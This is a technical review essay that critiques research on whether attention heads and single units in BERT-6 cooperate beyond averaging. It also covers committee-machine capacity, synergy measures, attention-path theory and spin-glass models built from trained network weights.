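Once attention heads or single units have specialized in different parts of a task, the network still has to combine their outputs. Kanter's group argues that the units cooperate, and that several together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. This claim has to be tested against a baseline of independent units, because those also gain from averaging out their noise. The group's most detailed evidence is in *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026), where "nodal" refers to single units and "NLP" stands for natural language processing.

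### Silencing most of a language model

BERT-6 is a small version of BERT with six transformer blocks. It predicts missing tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 30,522. Each block has 12 attention heads with 64 output units each, so it has 768 units for every position in the text.

Rosner and colleagues trained this network on 90,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. As in the group's experiments with image classifiers, they then froze everything up to the attention heads of the sixth block and trained a new output network, here with two layers, on the 768 units. To measure one head, they cut the connections from the other 704 units to the output network. They hid the words in 90,000 new text samples one at a time and recorded which token received the largest output field.

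A token counts as recognised if the network predicts it correctly at least once. The accuracy per token is the share of a token's occurrences that the network predicts correctly, averaged over the recognised tokens only. A third measure, the diagonal confidence, is the share of correct answers among the network's answers that are recognised tokens. Nearly all its answers are recognised tokens, so this measure is close to the ordinary accuracy over all hidden words.

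| Measure | One head | Two heads | Four heads | All twelve heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised tokens | 3,507 | 9,867 | 18,061 | 23,188 |
| Accuracy per token | 0.043 | 0.093 | 0.209 | 0.365 |
| Diagonal confidence | 0.176 | 0.286 | 0.455 | 0.614 |

The new text contained 28,273 different tokens. For 13,243 of them, at least one head recognised the token on its own. The twelve heads recognised about 10,000 more only in combination. Rosner and colleagues attribute the gain to cases where the summed fields select a token that none of the heads would have chosen separately.

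A token counts as recognised after a single correct prediction, so the count favours common tokens. Of the 9,386 tokens that occurred more than 100 times, 90 per cent were recognised by at least one head, compared with about 25 per cent of the rarer tokens.

### Single units and the crossover

With only one unit connected, the network recognised 3.7 tokens on average, with an accuracy of 0.405 on those tokens. Guessing at random among 3.7 tokens would give 0.27. The diagonal confidence was about 0.03, because the network answered almost every hidden word with one of these few tokens.

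Two units recognised 8.1 tokens with an accuracy of 0.233, compared with 0.123 for guessing. The accuracy per token kept falling up to about 12 units, then rose to 0.043 for the 64 units of one head and 0.365 for all 768. Rosner and colleagues call this turning point a crossover. In their explanation, adding units increases the number of possible answers, which makes guessing harder, but the units also cooperate, and beyond about 12 units the cooperation outweighs the added difficulty.

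BERT-6 showed the same pattern after fine-tuning for FewRel, a task where the network assigns one of 64 labels to the relation a sentence expresses. One unit recognised 4.5 labels with an accuracy of 0.36, against 0.22 for guessing. Two units recognised 9 labels with an accuracy of 0.23, against 0.11 for guessing. Here the turning point came at about six units, and 64 units recognised 62 labels.

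Adding up the accuracies on all tokens, instead of averaging them, makes the crossover easier to interpret. A network that ignores its input has a total of exactly 1, because its accuracy on each token is the probability that it outputs that token, and these probabilities sum to 1. For one unit of BERT-6 the total is about $3.7\times0.405=1.5$, and for two units it is 1.9, so the lead over guessing already grows from one unit to two, while the average accuracy falls. The total reaches about 150 for one head and 8,500 for all twelve. The average is the total divided by the number of recognised tokens, so it falls as long as that number grows faster than the total, and rises afterwards.

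Some turning point is unavoidable in FewRel, because the network can recognise at most 64 labels. Once it recognises nearly all of them, any further improvement must raise the average. Rosner and colleagues suggest that the crossover may be universal, but almost any classifier that recognises only a few labels at first and ends up accurate on all of them would show such a minimum.

The published averages do not show that two units, the smallest group that can cooperate, perform better together than the sum of what each adds alone. One unit exceeds the guesser's total by 0.5 and two units exceed it by 0.9, slightly less than twice as much. In FewRel the figures are 0.6 and 1.1.

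Even a single unit's lead over guessing is uncertain. The baseline of 0.27 is 1 divided by the average number of tokens a unit recognises, but that number varies between units. If half of them recognised 2 tokens and the other half 5.4, the average would still be 3.7, but guessing would score 0.34.

### An upper bound from geometry

Rosner and colleagues also calculated the maximum number of labels that a few units could select. In the FewRel experiment, the new output network has one layer. If only one unit is connected and its output is $a$, label $j$ receives the field $w_ja+b_j$, where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the label's weight and bias. Each field is a straight line in $a$, and the network selects the label whose line is highest at that value of $a$. Some lines may never be the highest, as an example with four invented labels shows.

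| Label | Weight | Bias | Selected when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | $a$ is below −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | $a$ is between −1 and 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | $a$ is above 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | never |

A plot of the labels shows the same result, with each label's weight on the horizontal axis and its bias on the vertical axis. The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would take around all the points, and only labels at the corners of its upper edge can win. At a weight of 0.5, the line from B to C has a height of 0.5, and D lies below it at 0.3. With a bias of 0.6, D would lie above the line and win for $a$ between 0.8 and 1.2. For $K$ connected units, each point has $K+1$ coordinates.

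The bound assumes the units can take any value. If $a$ always stayed between −0.9 and 0.9 in the example, the network would select only B, although three labels are possible. For single units of BERT-6, the number of recognised labels came very close to the bound. It fell short for pairs and even further short for groups of four. Rosner and colleagues suspect that the units' outputs do not cover the ranges in which the network would select the missing labels.

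They repeated the calculation with an untrained BERT-6 and found almost the same bound, but the untrained network predicted only about two labels, no matter how many units they connected. Training therefore does little to increase the number of labels the output layer could select. It mainly moves sentences with different labels into different ranges of the units' outputs. This comparison is a clear improvement on the group's papers on image classifiers, which did not report a control with untrained filters.

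The bound matters only for small groups of units. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched complete models for tokens that can never receive the highest score. The output layers of these models typically choose among tens of thousands of tokens using a few hundred to about a thousand inputs. They found no such tokens in 7 language models. Only 13 of 143 translation models had any, and nearly all of those tokens were rare or meaningless. A high bound does not imply high accuracy, because it counts the labels that could receive the highest score for some input, whether or not they would be correct.

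### Does the whole exceed the sum?

Accuracy per token is a poor measure for comparing groups of different sizes because it leaves out every token the network never gets right. A network that always answered "the" would recognise one token and have an accuracy of 1.0 on it, compared with 0.365 for the full set of heads. Counting unrecognised tokens as zeros removes this inflation, which is greatest for small groups. The table does this approximately, by multiplying the published averages.

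| Heads | Average accuracy over all 28,273 tokens | Sum of separate heads | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 1.1% | about 2% |
| 4 | 13% | 2.1% | about 13% |
| 12 | 30% | 6.4% | about 80% |

By this measure, twelve heads together achieve almost five times the sum of their separate accuracies. By ordinary accuracy, which the diagonal confidence approximates, heads working together fall short of the sum. Two heads predict 29 per cent of hidden words correctly, compared with a sum of 35 per cent, and four heads predict 46 per cent, compared with 70. The two measures give different results because common words dominate ordinary accuracy, and a single head already predicts many of those correctly.

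Independent units also exceed the sum when a network selects the largest of many fields, so exceeding the sum is not enough to show cooperation. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, the noise in every field is independent and normally distributed, and the average field of the correct label is one standard deviation above the others. The correct label then has the largest field in only 1.7 per cent of cases, because the largest of the 999 competing fields usually lies more than three standard deviations above their average. Four times as many independent units double the separation to two standard deviations and raise the accuracy to 12 per cent, seven times the original figure. With 16 times as many units, the accuracy reaches 76 per cent.

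With only two labels, the effect disappears. The same doubling of the separation raises the accuracy from 76 to 92 per cent, so the lead over chance grows from 26 to 42 points, much less than fourfold. The excess over the sum of the units' individual leads comes from the number of competing labels and does not require the units to have adapted to one another.

The last column of the table applies this calculation to BERT-6. It sets the separation for one head so that the accuracy matches the measured 0.5 per cent, then increases the separation with the square root of the number of heads. The model is crude because it treats all tokens as equally difficult, but it reproduces most of the gain from one head to four without assuming any cooperation. For twelve heads, it predicts much higher accuracy than the network achieves. Shared noise between heads may account for part of the shortfall, and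 some hidden words are impossible to guess from their context, however many heads the network has.

A better baseline would add one head's measured field for an occurrence of a hidden word to another head's measured field for a different occurrence of the same word. This would keep each head's own signal and noise but remove any coordination between heads on particular sentences. If the real combination performed better than this shuffled one, the heads would be compensating for one another's errors. Rosner and colleagues mention hidden correlations among the fields but do not report such a comparison.

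Their method of measuring single units also makes the sum too small. They trained the output network on all 768 units together, so each unit's weights are fitted to work alongside the other 767. Silencing the others tests the remaining unit with weights that were not trained for using it alone. Training a separate output network for each one would show how much information each unit or head provides alone, and the separate accuracies would probably be higher.

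*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), an earlier study of image networks, shows how much this choice can matter. It trained an output layer for the task on random subsets of a layer's units. Many different subsets did almost as well as the whole layer, if they were large enough. In a network trained to resist adversarial examples, a random tenth of the units gave a representation more than 90 per cent similar to the full one. Units that look dependent on one another under a shared output layer may therefore carry much the same information.

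Rosner and colleagues state that they tested one architecture on one classification task, with a small training set, and that their findings need validation on other tasks with more computing power. Training without dropout gave similar results, with slightly lower accuracies.

### What committee machines add to the argument

Rosner and colleagues use the committee machine, which decides by the majority vote of its perceptrons, to explain why cooperation should grow with the number of units. They compare a single perceptron, which has a capacity of 2 random examples per weight, with a committee of three, which has a capacity of about 3. The committee's capacity is higher because different members can be right on different examples. If the desired output is +1, the three votes can be + + +, + + −, + − + or − + +. A committee with an odd number $K$ of members has $2^{K-1}$ acceptable voting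 patterns per example and therefore $2^{(K-1)P}$ for $P$ examples, which is the number of internal representations in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*.

This theory demonstrates cooperation beyond averaging, which the measurements on BERT-6 do not. In *Storage capacity of correlated perceptrons*, Malzahn, Engel and Kanter describe a division of labour in which each perceptron has more examples than it can store, and the others compensate for its errors. The correlations they give between the votes of a three-member committee at its storage limit imply that all three members are right on one eighth of the examples and exactly two are right on the rest. Each member is therefore wrong on 29 per cent of the examples. If the errors were independent, the majority would be right only 79 per cent of the time, but it is always right because no two members are wrong on the same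 example.

The exact capacity has been hard to establish. *Lifted RDT based capacity analysis of the 1-hidden layer treelike sign perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2023) lists estimates and proven upper limits, in examples per weight, for committees in which each member has its own inputs.

| Members | Replica-symmetric estimate | Earlier proven limit | Stojnic's proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
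| 3 | 4.02 | 5.42 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 5.77 | 6.43 | 4.03 |
| 7 | 7.31 | 7.05 | 4.39 |

The replica-symmetric estimate for seven members exceeds even the earlier limit, so it must be wrong. According to Stojnic, earlier calculations indicated that replica symmetry breaking lowers the capacity. For three members, Rosner and colleagues use a value of about 3, which is below the proven limit of 3.43.

For large committees, replica-symmetric theory predicts that the capacity per weight grows as $\sqrt K$. Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, calls this completely wrong, because a proof limits the growth to $\log K$. Accounting for replica symmetry breaking lowers the estimate further, to about $\sqrt{\log K}$. Urbanczik calls the network "more powerful than the sum of its parts" because its capacity per weight still grows without limit as $K$ increases.

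This slow growth weakens the comparison with BERT-6, because an exponential number of acceptable patterns does not produce an exponential improvement in performance. Rosner and colleagues expect the exponential growth in patterns to eventually outweigh the decline in guessing accuracy, which falls only in proportion to the number of recognised labels. But as the number of members increases from 100 to 10,000, the number of acceptable patterns per example rises from about $2^{100}$ to about $2^{10{,}000}$, while $\sqrt{\log K}$ grows by only 41 per cent.

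The two settings also measure different things. A committee's capacity is the number of random labels it can fit perfectly when every member is trained to fit them. The BERT-6 experiment measures accuracy on new text with most of a trained network switched off. The committee shows that units can learn to compensate for one another's errors, but it does not predict a crossover at any particular number of units.

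### One frozen spin and one trained unit

Rosner and colleagues also contrast BERT-6 with spin glasses. In a ferromagnet, the average direction of a single spin shows whether the whole magnet points up or down. In a spin glass, an observer who knows the frozen direction of one spin, or of a few, cannot infer how the rest have frozen or how well the whole system has minimised its free energy. A unit in BERT-6 is different, they argue, because the few tokens it recognises are an identifiable contribution to the network's task.

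The contrast is useful as a warning against treating every network as a glass, but it mixes two questions. One is whether a component contributes to the overall goal, and the other is whether it reveals the state of the whole. In a Sherrington-Kirkpatrick magnet, the energy is a sum of contributions from single spins,

$$E=-\frac12\sum_i s_ih_i,\qquad h_i=\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j .$$

Each spin therefore makes a definite contribution to the energy, although calculating it requires the field from all the others. Likewise, the field of an output unit in FewRel is a sum of one term per connected unit, plus a bias. An observer who knows the 3.7 tokens that one unit of BERT-6 recognises cannot infer from them which tokens the other 767 units recognise, and in this respect the network resembles the spin glass more than the ferromagnet.

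The network is easier to interpret than a spin glass because its output units have names. Researchers who know that a particular field stands for the word "river" can give a meaning to the weights leading to it. A spin glass has no labelled outputs, and its order shows only in comparisons such as the overlap of two replicas. A Hopfield network lies between the two, since its units look as disordered as those of a spin glass until someone compares them with the stored patterns.

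### Synergy as a formal test

Accuracy mixes the information that units provide with the rule that turns fields into a choice. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose to test claims of "more than the sum" with information theory instead. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. For two units $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a correct answer $Y$, they divide the joint information into four parts:

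$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Red}+\text{Un}_1+\text{Un}_2+\text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information is available from either unit, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. If both units record the same coin toss, their information about it is redundant. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two separate tosses and $Y$ is whether they match, neither toss alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so the one bit of information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas accept a claim of emergence only if the synergy is positive.

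The difficulty is that the information from each unit and from the pair provides three equations for four unknowns. Researchers must add a definition of redundancy, and then

$$\text{Syn}=I(X_1,X_2;Y)-I(X_1;Y)-I(X_2;Y)+\text{Red}.$$

A common choice sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two units' separate contributions. Riedl and Rosas note that this is an upper bound on redundancy, and by the formula it also gives the largest possible synergy.

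With this choice, plain averaging can pass the test. Suppose two units measure the same normally distributed quantity, with independent noise of the same size as the signal. Each unit provides 0.50 bits about the quantity, and the pair provides 0.79. The redundancy is then 0.50 and the synergy 0.29, although the units merely repeat a measurement. Other definitions can give any synergy from 0 to 0.29, because none of the four parts can be negative. A positive value under the common definition therefore shows only that the pair provides more information than the better unit alone, not that it provides more than the sum of the two.

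*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application to language models. The researchers had models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families generate 100-token answers and recorded the strength of each attention head's output at every token. For DeepSeek, they used larger parallel modules called experts instead of heads. For every pair of heads, they calculated how much synergistic and redundant information the pair carried about its later activity. Heads in the middle layers had relatively more synergy, and heads in the early and late layers had more redundancy. The pattern was absent in Pythia at first and formed gradually during training.

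Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant quarter had the smallest effect. In one model, training only the more synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning produced larger gains than training random heads. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference.

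These interventions show that the synergy score identifies heads that matter for performance, but not that they matter because of synergy. The high-scoring heads lie mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from all layers. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring heads within the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from that of position. The score is also based on the strength of the heads' activity rather than on correct answers, and it covers only pairs of heads. Riedl and Rosas point out that the full decomposition becomes intractable for six or more units, so it could not be applied directly to the twelve heads of BERT-6.

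### A theory of how attention paths combine

In 2024, Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues, in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*, derived the combination of heads from a model instead of inferring it from silenced units. A path is a choice of one head in each layer. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers there are $H^L$ paths, which would be nearly three million for a network with the dimensions of BERT-6. In the model, the output is a sum over paths,

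$$f(x)\propto\sum_{\pi} v_\pi\cdot V_0\,\xi_\pi(x),$$

where $\xi_\pi(x)$ is the input as the heads along path $\pi$ mix it, $V_0$ is a shared first layer, and $v_\pi$ contains the product of the later weights along the path.

The model is a simplified transformer that has no nonlinear feedforward layers and in which every head computes its attention pattern from the original input instead of the previous layer's output. Tiberi and colleagues also fix the query and key weights, which determine the attention patterns. They calculate the average prediction over all settings of the remaining weights, where settings count more if they fit the training examples better and have smaller weights. They take the width $N$ and the number of examples $P$ to infinity at a fixed ratio.

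The prediction for a new input depends on how similar it is to each training example. The network's measure of similarity is

$$K(x,x')=\frac1{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\pi'}U_{\pi\pi'}\,C_{\pi\pi'}(x,x'),$$

where $C_{\pi\pi'}$ compares input $x$ as seen along path $\pi$ with input $x'$ as seen along path $\pi'$. The order parameter $U_{\pi\pi'}$ is the average overlap $v_\pi\cdot v_{\pi'}/N$ between the weights of the two paths. If the network is extremely wide compared with the number of examples, all paths have equal weight and the terms that compare different paths vanish. At finite width, training can strengthen useful paths, suppress harmful ones and correlate the weights of different paths.

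Tiberi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task. Each input is a noisy 30-step sequence that switches between two hidden states with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7 per step, and the network has to tell which probability applies. They designed two layers of two heads so that one of the four paths was about 94 per cent accurate alone. The other three performed at chance, about 50 per cent. Adding one of these three to the accurate path still improved the result because it helped to remove noise, while the other two made it worse.

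The clearest case of cooperation here is a path that performs at chance level alone but improves the whole network, which it could not do if the paths voted independently. In the trained network, the weights of the good path and the noise-removing path were strongly anticorrelated, much as the "ghost" unit in analogue hardware helps when the network subtracts its output. The network also suppressed the two harmful paths. As the network became wider, both effects weakened and accuracy fell.

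Tiberi and colleagues then tested the theory on a network with two layers of four heads that matches images by category. They trained all its weights by gradient descent on 528,000 examples from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They scored each head by summing the magnitudes of the entries of the theoretical $U$ that involve paths through that head. Removing a single head reduced accuracy roughly in line with its score. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads, a quarter of the network's parameters, without retraining caused only a marginal loss of accuracy on new Omniglot characters. It improved accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had never seen in training.

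The scores came from a calculation with only 600 training examples, so their agreement with the fully trained network is a real test, though a small one because it covers only eight heads. Tiberi and colleagues found the same saving of a quarter in a larger model with eight heads per layer. The theory's main gap is that it takes the attention patterns as given, so it explains how a network combines paths that attend to different things but not how the heads learn to attend to them.

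## Treating the neurons of a trained network as spins

Rosner and colleagues drew only a verbal analogy between a unit of BERT-6 and a frozen spin. Other researchers use the weights of a trained network as the couplings of a magnet with one spin per unit, and work out which magnetic phase results. As in a Hopfield network, the weights are frozen and the states of the units change, but nobody chose these weights with a magnet in mind.

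### A layered spin glass before training

Barney, Winer and Galitski (2024), in *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, replace every unit with a spin, including those in the input and output layers. The weight $J^{(k)}_{ij}$ between unit $i$ in layer $k-1$ and unit $j$ in layer $k$ becomes a coupling, and the energy is

$$E=-\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j}J^{(k)}_{ij}\,s_i^{(k-1)}s_j^{(k)} .$$

Spins in the same layer do not interact. The input spins can flip as freely as the others, so the magnet never receives an image.

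At high temperature the magnet is a paramagnet, in which every spin spends equal time up and down. Some kind of order appears below a melting temperature $T_c$. Before training, the weights are independent normal random numbers with variance $C/n$, where $n$ is the width of the previous layer. Barney and colleagues use the replica method to show that the ordered phase is then a layered version of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass, with broken replica symmetry. For $L+1$ layers of equal width,

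$$T_c=\sqrt{2C\cos\frac{\pi}{L+2}} .$$

With $C=1$, the melting temperature is 1 for two layers and approaches 1.41 for a very deep network. A spin in the middle of a deep network has neighbours in two layers instead of one, which doubles the variance of its field.

The replica method averages over random couplings, whereas a trained network is a single sample. For trained networks, Barney and colleagues therefore use equations that David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer published in 1977, which apply to one given set of couplings:

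$$m_i=\tanh\!\Big[\frac1T\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_jJ_{ij}^2\,(1-m_j^2)\,m_i\Big].$$

Here $m_i$ is the thermal average of spin $i$. The first sum is the field from its neighbours, and the second subtracts the part of that field that spin $i$ causes by influencing them. Above $T_c$ the only solution is $m_i=0$ for every spin. As the system cools, a small nonzero solution first appears at $T_c$.

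In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, this condition reduces to $T+1/T=\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix. Random couplings alone give $\lambda=2$ and a melting temperature of 1. Adding a pattern of strength $\theta>1$ produces an outlier eigenvalue at $\lambda=\theta+1/\theta$, as in a square weight matrix, so the melting temperature equals $\theta$.

### What training does to the magnet

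Barney and colleagues trained two kinds of network to recognise MNIST digits, each with three hidden layers of 512 units. One kind had units that could output only +1 or −1, like spins, and the other used ReLU. At the higher of two learning rates, the error rate fell to 2.7 per cent for the spin-like network and 1.9 per cent for the ReLU network. They recalculated $T_c$ after every pass through the training data.

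After some early fluctuation, the melting temperature grew as a power of the training time in both networks. The exponent dropped at about the time the error rate levelled off, but the temperature kept growing.

Training also changed the kind of order. In the random network, a huge number of solutions appears at $T_c$, as is typical of a glass. After training, a few eigenvalues had separated from the rest, and only one solution appeared, together with its mirror image. The change happened so early in training that the researchers repeated the run with a learning rate 100 times smaller. The melting temperature then stayed nearly constant for several passes through the data and began to rise at about the time the first eigenvalue separated.

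Most of the eigenvalues kept their original distribution while the few outliers grew, so larger weights alone do not explain the rise in the melting temperature $T_c$. Multiplying every coupling by 10 would also multiply $T_c$ by 10, but it would scale all the eigenvalues by the same factor.

### Hidden order on four spins

Barney and colleagues call the new phase hidden order. A model that the physicist Daniel Mattis proposed in 1976 is the simplest example of such order. Give each spin a fixed sign $x_i=\pm1$ and set the couplings to

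$$J_{ij}=x_ix_j .$$

For four spins with $x=(+1,-1,-1,+1)$, $J_{14}$ and $J_{23}$ are +1 and the other four couplings are −1. None of the triangles is frustrated, although the mixture of signs resembles a small spin glass. The product of the couplings around spins 1, 2 and 3 is $x_1^2x_2^2x_3^2=1$, and the product around every other closed loop is also 1.

Now define new spins $t_i=x_is_i$, which means turning spins 2 and 3 upside down. The energy becomes

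$$E=-\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j\,s_is_j=-\sum_{i<j}t_it_j ,$$

the energy of an ordinary ferromagnet.

| Original spins $s$ | New spins $t$ | Energy | Average of $s$ | Average of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + − − + | + + + + | −6 | 0 | 1 |
| + + − + | + − + + | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| + + + + | + − − + | +2 | 1 | 0 |

The configuration $s=x$ and its mirror image $s=-x$ have the lowest energy, and both have zero magnetisation. The order shows only in the average of $x_is_i$, so detecting it requires knowing $x$. Apart from a constant factor, the model is a Hopfield network with one stored pattern.

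With four spins, 8 of the 64 possible sets of coupling signs have this form. With 100 spins, only $2^{99}$ of the $2^{4950}$ possible sets do, so independent random weights would practically never produce one.

A trained network contains both a pattern and noise. Suppose the couplings are $J_0x_ix_j/N$ plus random numbers with standard deviation $J/\sqrt N$. Flipping the spins with $x_i=-1$ makes the first part a uniform ferromagnetic coupling and leaves the statistics of the noise unchanged, so the model becomes a ferromagnet with a well-understood kind of noise. *Statistical Physics of Transformers*, a master's thesis at Leiden University (Honkoop, 2026), reproduces de Almeida and Thouless's phase diagram, which shows ferromagnetic order at low temperature when $J_0$ is sufficiently larger than $J$. The pattern can prevail even though the noise is much larger in any single coupling, as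 with the outliers of a weight matrix.

Barney and colleagues speculate that the hidden order encodes the classification task. One solution and its mirror image are too few to distinguish ten digits, so the other outliers would have to contribute. Their equations are valid only close to the melting temperature, and they note that more solutions may appear below it, so a spin system that melts like a ferromagnet could still be glassy at low temperatures.

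### Pretrained transformers and shuffled weights

In *Ising models of deep neural networks*, Stosic, Stosic and Stosic (2022) had earlier built similar magnets from 11 published transformers. They summed the query, key and value weights and left out biases, normalisation and the residual connections that carry a layer's input past it. As a control, they shuffled each network's weights, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. They then estimated how many spin configurations have each energy.

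Trained weights usually allowed a wider range of energies than the same weights shuffled. For a 12-layer BERT, the range was 2.74 per spin before shuffling and 0.90 after. The specific heat peaked at a temperature of 0.11 for one of Meta's OPT models and 0.03 for its shuffled version. Other networks hardly differed from their shuffled versions. The range was 0.44 against 0.43 for one image classifier, and 0.22 against 0.19 for one of the Bloom language models.

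The published energies also violate an exact symmetry of the model. Couplings join only neighbouring layers, so flipping all the spins in every second layer reverses the sign of the energy, and the maximum energy must be the negative of the minimum. For BERT, the reported minimum is −2.01 and the reported range implies a maximum of 0.73, so the search evidently missed the true extremes. Correcting for the symmetry raises the range to at least 4.02 for the trained BERT and 1.04 for the shuffled one, so the trained network probably still has the wider range.

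Stosic and colleagues suggest using the energy range to judge a network's quality without test data, but their figures for the smallest OPT model are evidence against this.

| Share of weights shuffled | Energy range per spin | Increase in language-modelling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | – |
| 5% | 1.59 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.92 | 31.5% |
| 50% | 0.93 | 11,435% |

The range shrinks by 42 per cent while the model still works almost as well as before, then stays constant as the model breaks down completely.

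### Overlap curves

*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) compares replicas of the magnet instead of calculating its energies. The standard test network distinguishes the handwritten digits 0 and 1 using ten numbers per image. Its three hidden layers of 256 units each become 768 spins. As in the other constructions, each one-way connection becomes a coupling that acts equally in both directions.

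At each temperature, Li simulates 1,000 replicas with the same couplings. The simulation goes through the layers in turn and sets each spin to +1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2h/T})$, where $h$ is the spin's field. It repeats this 200 times. A whole layer can change at once because its spins do not interact with one another. Li then calculates

$$Q(T)=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}|q_{ab}| ,$$

the average size of the overlap over all pairs of the $n$ replicas. Taking absolute values prevents mirror images from cancelling. Plotted against temperature, $Q$ is the overlap curve. For 768 unrelated spins it would be about 0.03.

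The curve of a trained network rose clearly above that of a random one on cooling. The same happened for networks trained on CIFAR-10 images and on passages from Shakespeare. The curve also changed with the length of training, the number of digits to distinguish, the learning rate and the batch size. Networks trained on only 5 to 20 per cent of the training data had curves closer to those of random networks. When Li changed some of the labels at random, large overlaps persisted at higher temperatures and test accuracy fell.

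The overlap began to rise only after the loss and test accuracy had levelled off. At training steps 792 and 3,168, the network had the same loss and more than 99.9 per cent accuracy, but clearly different curves. Li takes this as a sign that the curve captures structure that ordinary measures miss. It also means that the magnet can change greatly without affecting the network's performance on the task.

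An experiment with a planted pattern gives the strongest evidence that the overlap curve can reveal something about behaviour. Li trained a network to give a fixed response to one random vector, then rescaled its weights to look like a normal random initialisation. The network's curve still differed from a random network's, and because of the rescaling, the size of the weights cannot explain the difference. Li then trained the planted network on CIFAR-10 at two learning rates. The two resulting networks had similar loss and accuracy but different overlap curves, and adding the planted vector to the inputs disrupted the one trained at the lower rate much more easily. However, the method failed when Li planted a visible pattern in the images.

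The curves show only an average, which cannot establish replica symmetry breaking, although Li presents them as a sign of it. In the Mattis model at zero temperature, every replica settles into $x$ or $-x$, so every overlap is +1 or −1 and $Q=1$, even though the model is not a glass. A value of 0.5 could mean that all pairs have an overlap of ±0.5, or that half the pairs are identical and the rest unrelated. High overlaps after training fit the hidden order of Barney and colleagues at least as well as a glass. A histogram of the individual overlaps could distinguish these two explanations. Li acknowledges using only the average and not studying how long the magnet takes to relax. The relaxation time matters because replicas of a cold glass may still be far from equilibrium after 200 rounds.

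The curve also depends on how the task is presented. With 32 numbers per image instead of ten, most networks that distinguished three or more digits had lower overlaps, closer to those of random networks. A low curve is therefore not a reliable sign of poor training.

### Spins in a compressed code

In June 2026, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, moved the spins from the units of the whole network to its compressed representation of the data. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. The latent variables serve as continuous spins, and the decoder's weights are the frozen disorder. For an image $x$ and a code $\mu$, the energy is

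$$H_x(\mu)=\ell\big(x,D(\mu)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\mu-m\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of the reconstruction $D(\mu)$. The second term penalises codes far from a preferred point $m$. If all codes have the same length, it reduces to a constant minus $\lambda\,m\cdot\mu$, which is how a magnetic field acts on spins.

This construction avoids part of the difficulty with the others, because its energy comes from the quantity that training reduces, but its link to spin glasses is weaker. Ascárate and colleagues prove that if the energy's derivatives do not grow too fast, the energy expands into products of latent variables, with coefficients that shrink quickly as the products get longer. The theorem does not show that the energy landscape is rugged, because it does not require the coefficients to be random or independent, and a smooth landscape with a single minimum can meet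 the same conditions.

They also use "replicas" in an unusual sense, to mean the codes of different images, each with its own energy function. Comparing these codes is like comparing the spins in two different pieces of alloy. The resulting overlap distribution is useful for describing how the data spread through the space of codes, but it does not reveal the states of one frozen system.

Strengthening the field concentrates the codes in a smaller region, which makes unusual images easier to detect by their distance from the rest. The probability that an unusual image received a higher anomaly score than a normal one rose from about 0.66 to 0.76 for photographs from a Mars rover, and from 0.74 to 0.79 for galaxies. Too much concentration harmed the reconstructions. Ascárate and colleagues interpret the best setting as the edge of a phase transition, but a simple trade-off between concentrated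 codes and accurate reconstructions would also make an intermediate field strength work best.

### Attention as a spin system

Spins can also represent attention decisions. *Boltzmann Attention* (2026) assigns a spin to each position in a text, with +1 for "attend" and −1 for "ignore". In sigmoid attention, which decides about each position separately, the spins have no couplings and are statistically independent. The usual softmax attention divides a fixed total among the positions, but it also has no learned couplings between pairs of positions. The paper adds such couplings. By this account, a standard attention head is more like a set of independent spins in a field than a spin glass.

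In 2025, Frank Huo and Neil Johnson proposed a different picture, in which the tokens are spin vectors and an attention head's query and key weights determine how they interact. The rest of the text then acts on the next token like a bath of spins. Bhattacharjee and Lee tested this picture on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025). They wrote 20 prompts about simple facts, each with a right and a wrong continuation, such as "Berlin" and "Rome". For each head, they calculated how much it should favour the right word over the wrong one and compared this with the whole model's preference.

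The head with the strongest correlation, about −0.70 (reported p < 0.001), was in the fourth of the 12 layers. The negative sign means that the head leaned towards the wrong word when the model favoured the right one. Bhattacharjee and Lee interpret the head as antagonistic.

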